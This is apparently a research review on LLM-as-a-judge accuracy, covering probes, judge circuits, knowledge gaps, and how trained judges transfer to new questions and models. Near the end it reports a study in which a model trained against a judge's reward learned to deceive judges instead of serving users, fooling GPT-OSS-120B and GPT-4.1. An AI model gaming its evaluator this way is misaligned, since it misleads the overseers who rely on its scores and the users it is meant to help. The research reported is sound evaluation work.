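In a second experiment, Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half of them did. The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. Yet a probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, on logical structures that were absent from its training data.

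Some of this performance came from how plausible the conclusions sounded, since a probe still reached an AUROC of 0.817 when the model saw no premises. But when the false conclusion only swapped the roles in the true one, AUROC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. The activations therefore also contained a judgment about whether the conclusion followed from the premises.

Most of that judgment even reached the model's output. The model chooses its answer by the margin

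$$m = u \cdot h_L$$

where $h_L$ is the final hidden state and $u$ is the difference between the output weights for "YES" and "NO". It answers "YES" whenever *m* is above zero. Ranking the conclusions by *m* gave an AUROC of 0.887, but the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so even the worst conclusions came out as "YES". Moving the cutoff from 0 to about 2.93 raised accuracy to 81.0%. Four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 81.4%, mostly by shifting the margins down until they centred on zero. Letting the model reason in writing raised it to 90.2%, which suggests that the extra computation improved the judgment as well as the cutoff.

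Adjusting a single number removed most of the deficit, which is strong evidence for the format explanation. A few labels would be enough to set that number. Larger models had less to gain. Qwen3-4B scored 93.2% with no help, and a probe's AUROC was only 0.010 higher than that of the model's own margin. Its remaining weakness appeared when the prompt asked for "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't. Its AUROC then fell as low as 0.03, meaning that it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round.

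The researchers also found a task on which the small model had no verdict to recover. An ant makes four to six moves on a grid, and the model judges a claim about where it ends up. Qwen3-0.6B again answered "YES" every time, but the margin's AUROC was only 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581. The constant "YES" came from a missing computation here, rather than from a misplaced cutoff as in the logic task. With only two or three moves, the probe's AUROC rose to 0.704, presumably because the model could sometimes track the ant's position.

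### One judgment in two formats

A judge's verdict can also depend on the scale it is given. Gemma-3-12B rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel et al., 2026) investigates the source of such disagreements in five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

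The five tasks were judging a sentence's grammar, whether a statement follows from a premise, how similar two sentences are, how positive a Yelp review is, and how helpful a reply from RewardBench is. Each task had two versions, one answered with a rating from 1 to 5 and the other with a category, such as yes or no.

The researchers treated each attention head and MLP as a node in a network, and each route from one node's output to another's input as an edge. To find the edges that matter, they paired prompts that had the same template and length but deserved opposite ratings, such as a five-star and a one-star review. They estimated the importance of an edge from sender *S* to receiver *R* as

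$$\text{Score}(S \to R) = m\,\big(S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{corr}}\big) \cdot \nabla R$$

where $S_{\text{clean}}$ and $S_{\text{corr}}$ are the sender's activations on the two prompts, and $\nabla R$ measures how strongly the model's expected rating responds to a change at the receiver. The factor *m* is +1 or −1, depending on which prompt the model rates higher, so that pairs in opposite directions don't cancel out. (Edges between different tokens use a slightly different formula.) A high score means that the edge carries a difference between the prompts and that this difference affects the rating.

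The scores are approximations, so the researchers checked them by running the model on one prompt while restoring only the top-scoring edges from its run on the other prompt. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring 200 edges or fewer recovered nearly all of the difference in rating. For comparison, the grammar task in Gemma-3-12B has about 1.46 million candidate edges.

They then compared the edges for ratings with those for categories. They call the edges common to both formats the Latent Evaluator, which sits in the middle and late layers. The other edges belong to format-specific parts, which mostly convert the judgment into a number or a word near the end of the network. Of the 17 attention heads they analysed for Gemma-3-12B's grammar task, 3 were shared, 9 served only ratings and 5 served only categories.

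Disabling the shared evaluator made judgments collapse. In four of the five models, it generally did less damage to scores on knowledge questions than disabling the same number of randomly chosen components. That comparison is a lenient standard, though. Without the shared evaluator, Qwen2.5-7B's score on clinical questions fell from 78% to 48%, which looks well preserved only because random removal lowered it to 20%.

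In the most direct test, the researchers recorded the shared evaluator's activations while a model gave a high rating, then inserted them while the same model answered a category question to which it would normally say "No". If the shared evaluator carries the judgment, the answer should change to the positive label. The table shows how often it did, with asterisks marking results from 26 pairs or fewer.

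| Task | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-14B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Gemma-3-12B (%) | Gemma-3-27B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 100.0* | 91.7* | 25.0* | 14.9 | 0.0 |
| Following from a premise | 99.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Similarity | 100.0 | 5.1 | – | 50.0 | 96.8 |
| Reviews | 66.4 | 31.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Replies | 100.0 | 41.2 | 22.2* | 7.7* | 5.3* |

In Qwen2.5-7B, three tasks other than reviews had enough pairs for a reliable estimate, and the transplant flipped at least 99% of verdicts on those tasks. In the other models, it flipped fewer than half of the verdicts in 16 of 19 combinations.

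Feldhus and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the format-specific parts. For example, the task of judging whether a statement follows from a premise has three competing labels, which may dilute the transplanted signal. They acknowledge that the shared evaluator might instead represent the judgment differently across formats. As evidence against this, they show that a simpler intervention worked more widely. Adding a single direction, calculated from grammar ratings, to the shared evaluator in Qwen2.5-7B raised the model's average rating from 2.75 to 4.94 when it judged whether a statement follows from a premise.

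Their other results give less support to a judgment that is independent of format. A direction calculated from yes/no prompts lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average similarity rating from 2.86 to 2.08 when it should have raised it. In 22 of 24 combinations, transplants from category questions into rating questions produced a rating of 4 or 5 in fewer than 7% of pairs. The researchers also attribute these results to the format-specific parts, but a shared judgment that rarely transfers from category questions to rating questions is hard to distinguish from two partly separate judgments.

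### Inconsistent verdicts and wrong ones

The two-part account explains how a model can give conflicting verdicts on different scales, and brief practice with one scale might well fix that conflict. It does much less to explain why a verdict is wrong. A successful transplant shows that the shared evaluator can push the output towards "Yes", but not that it does so for the right answers. The paired prompts were clear opposites, and the models gave each verdict as a single token without reasoning first. None of the tasks involved checking a long argument.

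Feldhus and colleagues also tested how well judgments read from the activations matched human labels. On sentence similarity, reading the activations instead of the stated rating sometimes helped a lot. Llama-3.1-8B's stated ratings had a correlation of 0.71 with human scores, while a probe trained on human scores reached 0.89. On RewardBench, the task closest to how people use judges, correlations ranged from 0.29 to 0.54 for internal readings and from 0.28 to 0.52 for stated ratings. If half of the RewardBench replies were labelled as preferred and half as rejected, the internal correlations would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.67 to 0.81. So these models' errors on RewardBench mostly arose before the judgment reached the output. Linking a grader's rating more closely to its judgment would presumably not help either when the grader overlooks a missing step in a proof.

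### Open-ended answers

In Kapoor and colleagues' experiment on open-ended answers, good performance required LoRA, and a probe on unchanged activations was not enough. Li and Zhu's small network used unchanged activations to rank mathematics solutions, and the ranking was useful but far from perfect. The near-perfect probe results above come from narrow tasks, such as adding two numbers or checking a short inference, in which the model computes something close to the verdict anyway. When a model reads an open-ended answer, it may not compute whether the answer is right.

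The model may still have the knowledge, because a probe can find only what the model computes for a particular input, and its weights may hold facts that it didn't use. LoRA can change what the model computes, and the labels that brought most of the gain were too few to supply much new knowledge. Kapoor and colleagues' result is therefore still evidence for the format explanation, if that explanation covers more than learning to report a verdict the model has already formed. Training probably also had to get the model to use what it knew to form the verdict.

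## Experiments on missing knowledge

Nobody knows exactly which facts a model has learned, so measurements inside it can't settle whether it judges wrongly because it lacks a fact. Some researchers therefore control the model's knowledge directly. They teach it something new, later change what they taught it, or put the answer in the prompt, and observe what happens to its verdicts.

### Judging a fact before stating it

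In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre invented 150 facts, 25 in each of six areas such as medicine and politics. One is that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They produced ten paraphrases of each fact and fine-tuned eight open models on the resulting 1,500 sentences. The models had 3 to 14 billion parameters, with a smaller and a larger one from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2).

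The training sentences only stated the facts, with no questions or verdicts. After each pass through the data, the researchers asked the model to name the cure and, separately, to judge whether Hoibalbali was the cure. They asked the second question in two ways, whether the answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, so that a habit of replying "True" would not raise the score.

In every model family and at both sizes, models could verify the facts before they could produce them. For a while, verification could be well above chance while generation was near zero. More training usually closed the gap, sooner in the larger models, but Phi-4 Mini still had a gap at the end. When the researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated sentences, generation collapsed, while verification fell gradually and levelled off well above generation.

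This conflicts with the idea of a general evaluation deficit. On a balanced test, a model that can't produce any of the answers has a solve-and-compare baseline of at most 50%, so these models judged better than their own answers would predict. They also hadn't practiced judging these facts, although their developers had already trained them as assistants, and that training may have included judging. Davidson and colleagues point out that West and colleagues found the opposite pattern on a different class of tasks, and that the two patterns may have different causes.

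The verification test was fairly easy, though. The false statements described in the appendix pair an invented name with a real one, such as Hoibalbali with malaria. A model could pass by recognising that two strange names had appeared together, without having to choose between Hoibalbali and another invented cure for the same disease.

### Accepting the old answer and the new one

In a further experiment, Davidson and colleagues replaced the original answer to each question with a new one in every training sentence and continued training. The models soon gave the new answer when asked and almost stopped giving the old one. But when they judged answers, they accepted both. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state and note that nothing in the training data indicated that the old answer was wrong.

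Practice with the verdict format might not fix this failure. The models could already give a verdict and recognise the current answer, but they had not learned that it replaced the earlier one, and they would not learn this from labels on other questions. Such labels might still teach them a general habit of answering the question first and rejecting any different answer when only one can be right. The prompt already left room for this by asking for reasoning before the verdict. Davidson and colleagues did not train any model on verdicts, so nobody knows whether practice would have taught the habit.

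GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a milder version of the problem in a test based on the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. The models judged statements that gave the wrong song for a particular rank and week. They were less likely to reject a statement if the song had held that rank in a nearby week than if the song was picked at random from the top ten. After adjustment for the year and the distance in weeks, the odds of rejection were about 40% lower for both models. The effect was strongest for songs from one week earlier or later.

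### Prices, scores and lottery numbers

To test whether verification also comes first in commercial models, Davidson and colleagues used real facts with different amounts of coverage: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games, and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery, all from 2002 to 2024. They made false statements by changing index values by up to 2%, scores by up to ten points, and two of the five main lottery numbers.

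The models could neither produce nor verify the most obscure facts. They could verify some better-known facts that they couldn't produce, and could do both for the best-known facts. The table gives averages over these three kinds of fact. The baseline column is calculated from the share of answers each model could produce, assuming that its own wrong answer never matches the false statement.

| Model | Answers produced (%) | Solve-and-compare baseline (%) | Judging accuracy (%) | True statements accepted (%) | False statements rejected (%) |
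|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45 | 72.5 | 73 | 82 | 64 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30 | 65 | 63 | 71 | 54 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0 | 50 | 39 | 49 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 | 82.5 | 83 | 82 | 83 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62 | 81 | 82 | 89 | 75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36 | 68 | 67 | 78 | 56 |

Davidson and colleagues report that models judged answers much more accurately than they produced them, by 28 percentage points for GPT 5.4. But guessing gets half the verdicts right and almost none of the answers. After accounting for guessing, five of the six models judged within two points of the accuracy their own answers would predict, so they show neither a deficit nor a surplus in overall accuracy. The sixth, the smallest GPT model, judged worse than chance.

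However, the models made different errors from a judge that solves the problem and compares answers. Such a judge with GPT 5.4's knowledge would accept 45% of true statements and reject virtually every false one. GPT 5.4 accepted 82% of the true statements and rejected 64% of the false ones. It apparently recognised many true statements that it couldn't have produced, and accepted many false ones because they looked plausible.

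More reasoning did not help much. When the researchers raised GPT 5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium, it produced no more of the answers. It accepted more true statements (90%) but rejected slightly fewer false ones (61%). The smaller GPT 5.4 mini also accepted more true statements (91%, up from 71%) and rejected fewer false ones (43%, down from 54%). If lack of computation were the main problem, extra reasoning should have helped the models tell true statements from false ones. Instead, it mostly made the GPT models more lenient, as one would expect if they lacked the facts to reason from.

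### Questions the judge can and cannot answer

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) assumes that a judge without a reference answer must, in effect, solve the question again, so the judge's AUROC should depend on how often it can solve such questions. The paper limits this claim to questions with a single answer and excludes cases where a quick check, such as looking at the units, can expose an error. The results on invented facts are hard to reconcile with even this narrower claim, because models verified answers they couldn't yet produce.

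*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested the link question by question, using eleven judge models and 100 questions from each of 21 tasks. Each judge first answered the questions itself, then marked three weaker models' answers as correct or incorrect, writing out its reasoning both times.

On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored an F1 of 90.8 on questions it had solved and 35.3 on those it had not. In the three datasets the study reports in detail, all eleven judges scored higher on the questions they had solved.

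This looks like strong support for the knowledge explanation, but Lin and colleagues show that much of the difference has another cause. Questions that defeat a strong judge usually defeat weaker models too, so most of the answers in that group are wrong. F1, as used here, gives credit for accepting right answers. If a share *q* of the answers is right, a judge that approves everything scores

$$F_1 = \frac{2q}{1+q}$$

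With 80% right answers in one group and 25% in the other, that judge would score 89 and 40 without any relevant knowledge. The real judges also marked too many answers as correct. On average, the share each one marked correct was between 11 and 22 percentage points higher than the true share.

To remove this effect, Lin and colleagues calculated a partial correlation, which measures how closely two things go together once a third is held fixed:

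$$r_{GJ \mid A} = \frac{r_{GJ} - r_{GA}\,r_{JA}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{GA}^2)(1 - r_{JA}^2)}}$$

Here *G* records whether the judge solved the question, *J* whether its verdict was right, and *A* whether the answer it judged was right. Each *r* is the ordinary correlation between two of these. On MMLU-Pro, the partial correlation ranged from 0.13 to 0.29. Across the three datasets, it was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases and never reached 0.5. Lin and colleagues conclude that judging is largely independent of solving.

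That conclusion seems too strong. A lenient judge will approve a right answer whether or not it could have solved the question, so solving ability can matter mainly when the answer is wrong. The partial correlation averages over both cases and can hide a strong link in one of them. Better evidence comes from wrong answers to MMLU-Pro questions that the judges had solved themselves. Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only around 60% on these. Some of their own right answers may have been lucky guesses, but missing knowledge can hardly explain all of the errors, and the format explanation fits them better.

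Having judges compare two answers to the same question avoids lenient approval. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) contains 350 pairs, each with one right and one wrong GPT-4o answer to the same difficult question. A verdict counted only if the judge picked the right answer in both orders of presentation. The researchers also had four of the judges solve the questions themselves.

| Model | All, solving (%) | All, judging (%) | Mathematics, solving (%) | Mathematics, judging (%) | Coding, solving (%) | Coding, judging (%) |
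|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 56.6 | 58.9 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6 | 64.3 | 60.7 | 66.1 | 88.1 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7 | 56.9 | 63.3 | 69.6 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3 | 47.1 | 37.5 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 26.2 |

Overall, the two abilities look closely matched, and Tan and colleagues conclude that they are highly correlated. But a model can score equally on both and still judge less accurately than its solving ability would allow. Suppose Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved each question, chose the response that matched its answer, and guessed at random if neither did. It would score at least 64.6%, and up to 82% if its own mistakes never matched the wrong response. Its actual score was 64.3%, slightly below that range.

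All four models judged mathematics better than they solved it but judged code worse than they wrote it. A judge can easily compare two final numbers, but even after writing a correct program itself, it can't immediately see which of two other programs is faulty. It would have to trace them or run tests, so the coding deficit may come partly from limited computation. With only 56 mathematics pairs and 42 coding pairs, the exact differences are uncertain.

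Other studies link judges' accuracy to difficulty. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found that forecasts using a judge's average accuracy overstated about twofold the gain from judging on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Forecasts using the judge's accuracy on each task matched a simulation to within 0.2 points. For the 2025 study *No Free Labels*, people labelled 1,200 model responses, some to new finance questions. OwnYourAI's *Unpacking the Biases and Challenges of LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a company summary of that study, reports that judges performed poorly on questions they could not answer themselves.

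In *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation*, Oh and colleagues let model judges reply "I don't know" when grading. The models rarely did so, and they graded answers to questions they could not answer themselves.

### Judges that answer first

If a judge has the knowledge but doesn't use it, making it answer the question first should help. Tan and colleagues prompted GPT-4o either to give only the better response or to write its own answer before analysing the two responses. Accuracy rose from 50.9% to 56.6% with the second prompt. It improved by about 6 points on knowledge and reasoning and by 9 on mathematics, but fell slightly on coding. Since the first prompt didn't require any explanation, some of the gain may come from the additional reasoning.

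Lin and colleagues also put the judge's own earlier answer in the prompt as a reference. The partial correlation between solving and judging rose by 0.35 on average, and on MMLU-Pro it reached 0.41 to 0.59. A rise was almost inevitable, because a judge that compares everything with its own answer will be right mostly when that answer is right.

On MMLU-Pro, having the judge answer the question first beat ordinary written reasoning only for judges that answered more than about half of the questions correctly. Weaker judges rejected correct answers because they differed from their own wrong ones. Answering first therefore helps a judge use the knowledge it has, as the format explanation predicts, but it also makes the judge's verdicts more limited by gaps in that knowledge.

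### Supplying the missing information

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak tested what happens when a judge gets the information it lacks. In one example, a user asks what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replies that the passages it retrieved don't say. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three separate runs. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range.

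On the LLM-AggreFact benchmark, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 56.5% to 58.7% without the source text and 77.5% to 79.5% with it. Their prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, yet the worst judge with the source beat the best one without it by about 19 points. Practice at judging could not have closed this gap, because a judge without the source cannot tell from its input or general knowledge what a particular document contains.

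A reference answer is a more direct kind of help, but it suits only some tasks. Kumar and colleagues found that references helped on questions with a single answer. On news summaries, where many different versions are acceptable, a reference summary alone left balanced accuracy at 55.2%, no better than the 56.5% without one. Placed beside the source article, it removed 82% of the precision that the article had added. Hu and colleagues found a similar contrast between factual questions and role-play. OwnYourAI's summary of *No Free Labels* likewise reports that good human-written references greatly improved agreement with human graders. (Wu and Raghunathan used reference solutions differently, as a training signal.)

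A judge model given a reference answer may still grade by what it learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) told 13 judge models to grade answers against a supplied reference, then replaced the correct reference with a wrong one. Answers that matched the wrong reference should then have passed. On SciQ, a set of science questions, random replacements lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%, but GPT-5's only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Qwen3-30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, while its reasoning version fell only to 85.2%.

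The researchers also tested replacements that matched what the judge believed, and accuracy stayed almost the same as with the true reference. The judges could evidently compare an answer with a reference and report the result, so Lee and colleagues doubt that trouble with instructions or format caused the failures. The judges did not lack knowledge either, since they failed more on stable facts, which they presumably knew well, than on fast-changing ones.

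The judges were supposed to follow the reference, though some of the replacements were absurd enough to make refusing to credit them understandable. Sun and colleagues suspect a similar failure in models that grade mathematics, where the model relies on its own solution instead of assessing the work it was given. A firmer instruction reduced GPT-4o's drop on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2. Lee and colleagues suggest training judges on examples of such conflicts, but they did not try it.

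### Splitting the effect of training

None of these experiments measures how practice changes the judge's verdicts on questions it can solve and on questions it can't. An experimenter could measure this by having the judge answer every question several times before training and sorting the questions by whether it usually succeeds. The judge would then assess equal numbers of right and wrong answers in each group, before and after training. The figures below are invented to illustrate what each explanation might predict if the judge can solve 70% of the questions.

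| Explanation | Solvable, before (%) | Solvable, after (%) | Unsolvable, before (%) | Unsolvable, after (%) | All, before (%) | All, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 75 | 95 | 55 | 57 | 69 | 84 |
| Knowledge | 95 | 96 | 55 | 57 | 83 | 84 |
| Capacity | 75 | 78 | 55 | 56 | 69 | 71 |

The format and knowledge rows end with the same overall accuracy, so the final score alone isn't enough to distinguish them. A large rise in accuracy on solvable questions favours the format explanation. If the judge already does well on those and errs mostly on unsolvable ones, missing knowledge is the more likely cause. Persistent errors on solvable questions suggest limited capacity, especially if they become rarer when the judge can write out more reasoning. Short factual answers would make the cleanest test, because judging them rarely requires knowledge beyond what is needed to solve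 the question.

A large rise on unsolvable questions would be harder to interpret. The labels might have taught the model new facts or a shortcut, or training might have brought out an ability to recognise answers it can't produce, like the one Davidson and colleagues found. Having the model answer the questions again after training would show whether it had also become better at solving them.

No study discussed here has filled in this table. Lin and colleagues come closest to filling in the "before" columns, but they tested only untrained judges, and their groups contained different shares of right answers. Tan and colleagues compared trained judges with the models they started from. Training by the developer Skywork raised accuracy on JudgeBench from 40.9% to 53.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 52.3% to 57.4% for the 70B version. Tan and colleagues did not split those gains by whether the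 original model could solve the questions.

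## Whether trained judging carries over to new questions and models

Testing a trained judge on unfamiliar material can also show what it learned. If the format explanation is right, the judge should do well on subjects missing from its training data and on answers from other models. It should also be able to give a new kind of verdict, such as choosing between two answers after being trained to score one, though it may need some further training first. A judge that has learned the superficial features of good answers, such as length or fluent style, should do well only where those features still accompany quality.

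A fall in accuracy on new material isn't enough to show poor transfer, because the new material may be harder for every judge. A fairer measure is the share of the gain from training that carries over:

$$T = \frac{B_{\text{trained}} - B_{\text{untrained}}}{A_{\text{trained}} - A_{\text{untrained}}}$$

Here *A* is the judge's score on material like its training data, and *B* is its score on new material. A value of 1 means the whole gain carries over. A negative value means training made the judge worse on the new material.

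### Four early judge models

Early evidence was discouraging. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024; same first author as the later *Think-J*) tested four open judge models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, all descended from Meta's LLaMA. JudgeLM and PandaLM compare two answers, Prometheus scores one answer at a time, and Auto-J does both. Each judge came with its own test set, and the study ran all four judges on every set.

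| Judge | JudgeLM's test, accuracy (%) | PandaLM's test, accuracy (%) | Auto-J's test, agreement (%) | Prometheus's test, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.398 |
| PandaLM | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.417 |
| Auto-J | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.614 |
| Prometheus, choosing between answers | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | – |
| Prometheus, scoring each answer | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | 0.864 |
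| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.742 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that each judge does best on its own kind of test and much worse elsewhere. Their results support this mainly where a test required a different kind of verdict. Auto-J beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test, and JudgeLM came within a point of PandaLM. But JudgeLM and PandaLM did badly at scoring single answers, and Prometheus did very badly at choosing between two. Much of Prometheus's failure came from the form of the verdict, since its accuracy on JudgeLM's test more than doubled when it scored the two answers separately and the researchers compared the scores.

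Other results suggest that the judges relied on surface features. LLMBar, a test of judges, includes four sets of answer pairs in which the wrong answer looks better, for example because it is longer or more fluent. The four judges picked the right answer in 17% to 47% of these pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4 picked it in 64% to 77%.

Training had also made the judges less flexible. Adding worked examples to JudgeLM's prompt lowered its accuracy on its own test from 82.4% to 68.6%, and when the researchers asked it to reason before its verdict, it still answered in its old format. In the published version of the study, Huang, Bu and colleagues (2025) retrained JudgeLM to write its reasoning first. It then scored 75.2% on a safety test it hadn't been trained for, compared with 85.6% after training on verdicts alone. With reasoning written by OpenAI's o1, accuracy fell further,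 to 72.4%.

To find out what such judges learn, Huang and colleagues trained three models on each judge's data: a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model that wrote its verdicts, the same model with a classifier in place of its text output, and DeBERTa, an older model about 20 times smaller, also used as a classifier. The models scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3% respectively on JudgeLM's test, and 72.4%, 70.9% and 72.3% on PandaLM's. DeBERTa fell well behind only on Auto-J's test, probably because it could read just 512 tokens of each example. The three models also agreed with one another much more than with GPT-4. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning turns a judge into a classifier for one task.

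DeBERTa's success weakens the format explanation. If training had taught Vicuna to use its much larger store of knowledge, Vicuna should have clearly outperformed DeBERTa. A judge could evidently score well on these tests without that knowledge, so a high score is weak evidence that training taught the model to use it. However, Huang and colleagues compared the judges with GPT-4, not with the same models before training. A 7-billion-parameter judge may trail GPT-4 on new material and still be better than it was before training.

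### Answers from newer models

Developers train a judge on answers from existing models, but users will want it to grade answers from later ones. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) simulated this with nine open models in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They had each model answer every question 20 times and measured how often it was right. On DeepScaleR, a collection of olympiad-style mathematics problems, the models fell into two groups. Four weaker, mostly older models, including Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2 7B, were right 17% to 26% of the time. The stronger, mostly newer models, including Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B, were right 42% to 50% of the time.

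Each judge saw two answers written by the same model, one right and one wrong, and had to pick the right one. This meant a judge couldn't succeed by recognising which model writes better answers or which questions are hard. A verdict counted as correct only if the judge picked the right answer in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25%.

Singh and colleagues trained three judges, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B, on about 70,000 pairs, using explanations and verdicts sampled from GPT-4o. They compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the correct outputs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes correct outputs more probable relative to incorrect ones, and with a combination of the two. The table shows their DeepScaleR results, averaged over the three judges.

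| Training answers | Test answers | Test questions | Untrained (%) | SFT (%) | DPO (%) | SFT and DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older models | Older models | Unseen | 35.1 | 46.5 | 54.8 | 62.2 |
| Older models | Newer models | Unseen | 31.6 | 43.5 | 51.4 | 57.9 |
| Newer models | Newer models | Unseen | 31.6 | 44.6 | 56.6 | 63.8 |
| Newer models | Newer models | Seen in training | 31.6 | 46.6 | 62.5 | 71.3 |

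Judges trained on older models' answers were less accurate on newer models' answers, whichever training method was used. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.0 points with SFT, 3.4 with DPO and 4.3 with both, and the drop for individual judges ranged from 0.9 to 6.2. Untrained judges' accuracy also fell, by 3.5 points, so most of the drop probably occurred because stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot, though Singh and colleagues interpret it as a failure to generalise. The gain from training carried over almost completely, with *T* between 0.97 and 1.04 for the three methods, as we would expect if training had taught the judges something general about comparing solutions.

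Retraining on newer models' answers still helped, adding 1.1 points with SFT, 5.2 with DPO and 5.8 with both. The gains with DPO and with the combination were larger than the drop. The retrained judges could also replace the old ones for most purposes. On older models' answers, they scored between 3.3 points below and 2.1 points above the judges trained on those answers. Training an existing DPO judge further on newer answers was less effective than training a new one. In the better of two settings, Llama-3.1-8B got about half of the benefit and the other two judges got little or none.

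The drop on unseen questions is better evidence that transfer is limited. The untrained judges were equally accurate on both sets of questions, so the drop must come from training. For judges trained and tested on newer models' answers, the drop averaged 2.0 points with SFT, 5.9 with DPO and 7.5 with both, and it reached 10.2 for Mistral-24B. The answers to both sets of questions were new to the judges, so they had evidently remembered something about the questions they trained on. They may have learned the correct final answers, as Cobbe and colleagues suspected of their verifiers. Even so, 81% to 86% of the average gain remained on unseen questions.

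The effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge. Newer models' answers lowered accuracy by at most 1.8 points, retraining raised it by 1.3 to 4.4, and unseen questions lowered it by 1.1 to 4.5. All the models in the study date from 2024 or early 2025, and a judge grading a much stronger model may lose more accuracy.

### Models trained against a judge

Using a judge's scores as the reward for training another model is a harder test of the judge, because training steers that model towards whatever the judge rates highly, including answers it overrates. Liu and colleagues trained three small models this way for up to 1,200 steps, using the Qwen3 judges they had trained to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's scores. As a fixed gold standard, they had GPT-OSS-120B grade the models' answers to 1,000 held-out requests.

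The trained judges agreed well with the gold standard on an ordinary test. Training raised Qwen3-14B's agreement from 42 to 88 when it judged without written reasoning, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. But for every model trained against a non-reasoning judge, the judge's scores kept climbing, in most cases to the maximum of 9, while the gold standard's scores rose at first and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it.

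Criteria that GPT-OSS-120B wrote for each request raised the untrained 14B judge's agreement from 42 to 61, which suggests that much of its original shortfall came from not knowing the standard. The criteria raised the trained judge's agreement only from 88 to 90, and models trained against that judge still ended up with low scores from the gold standard.

Models trained against reasoning judges did much better by the gold standard, although the judges' earlier test results would not have predicted this. The 4B reasoning judge had an agreement of 86, slightly lower than the 14B judge without reasoning. An 8B reasoning judge trained only by reinforcement learning, without first imitating GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, also had an agreement of 86, but the models trained against it failed in the same way as those trained against non-reasoning judges.

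The high scores were misleading too. When Liu and colleagues read the answers of a Llama-3.1-8B model trained against the 4B reasoning judge, they found that it had learned to deceive judges instead of doing what users asked. GPT-OSS-120B failed to detect this, even after the researchers revised its instructions several times. The model also deceived GPT-4.1, which preferred its answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time when judging a public creative-writing benchmark.

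So an agreement of 88 on answers from the same source as the training data is weak evidence of how a judge will handle answers selected for its mistakes. The smaller judges may still have learned more than surface marks. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 made similar mistakes without this judge training, so the weakness isn't specific to trained judges. The smaller judges had also learned from GPT-OSS-120B's scores, and even perfect imitation would have copied its blind spots.

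### Studies that found better transfer

Several studies report that judging skill carries over well. Kapoor and colleagues found that it carried over to new subjects and to other models' answers, and Li and colleagues' consistency training improved agreement on new topics and styles. Li and Zhu trained their small network on school or competition mathematics and used it on olympiad problems, where it chose solutions nearly as well as a 7-billion-parameter process reward model. They did not train a version on olympiad problems, so it is unknown how much performance, if any, the network lost by training on different problems.

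Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Qwen3-8B with LoRA on graded answers from eight models. The resulting judge estimated how likely Qwen3-32B's answers were to be right, although it had never trained on that model's answers. Its calibration error was 0.029, compared with 0.073 for Qwen3-32B's own confidence. The judge transferred less completely to another dataset. It ranked answers better than a judge trained on that dataset, but needed 5% of the dataset's labels to match the other judge's accuracy and calibration.

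Part of this success may come from recognising hard questions, an ability that could not help Singh and colleagues' judges. Xiao and colleagues report that it does come partly from models finding similar things difficult. Knowing which questions are hard in one dataset may not help much in another. *No Answer Needed* (2025) describes probes that predicted from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. Some worked well on other datasets, but others seemed to have learned cues specific to one dataset. Probes on the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, transferred between the most pairs of datasets.

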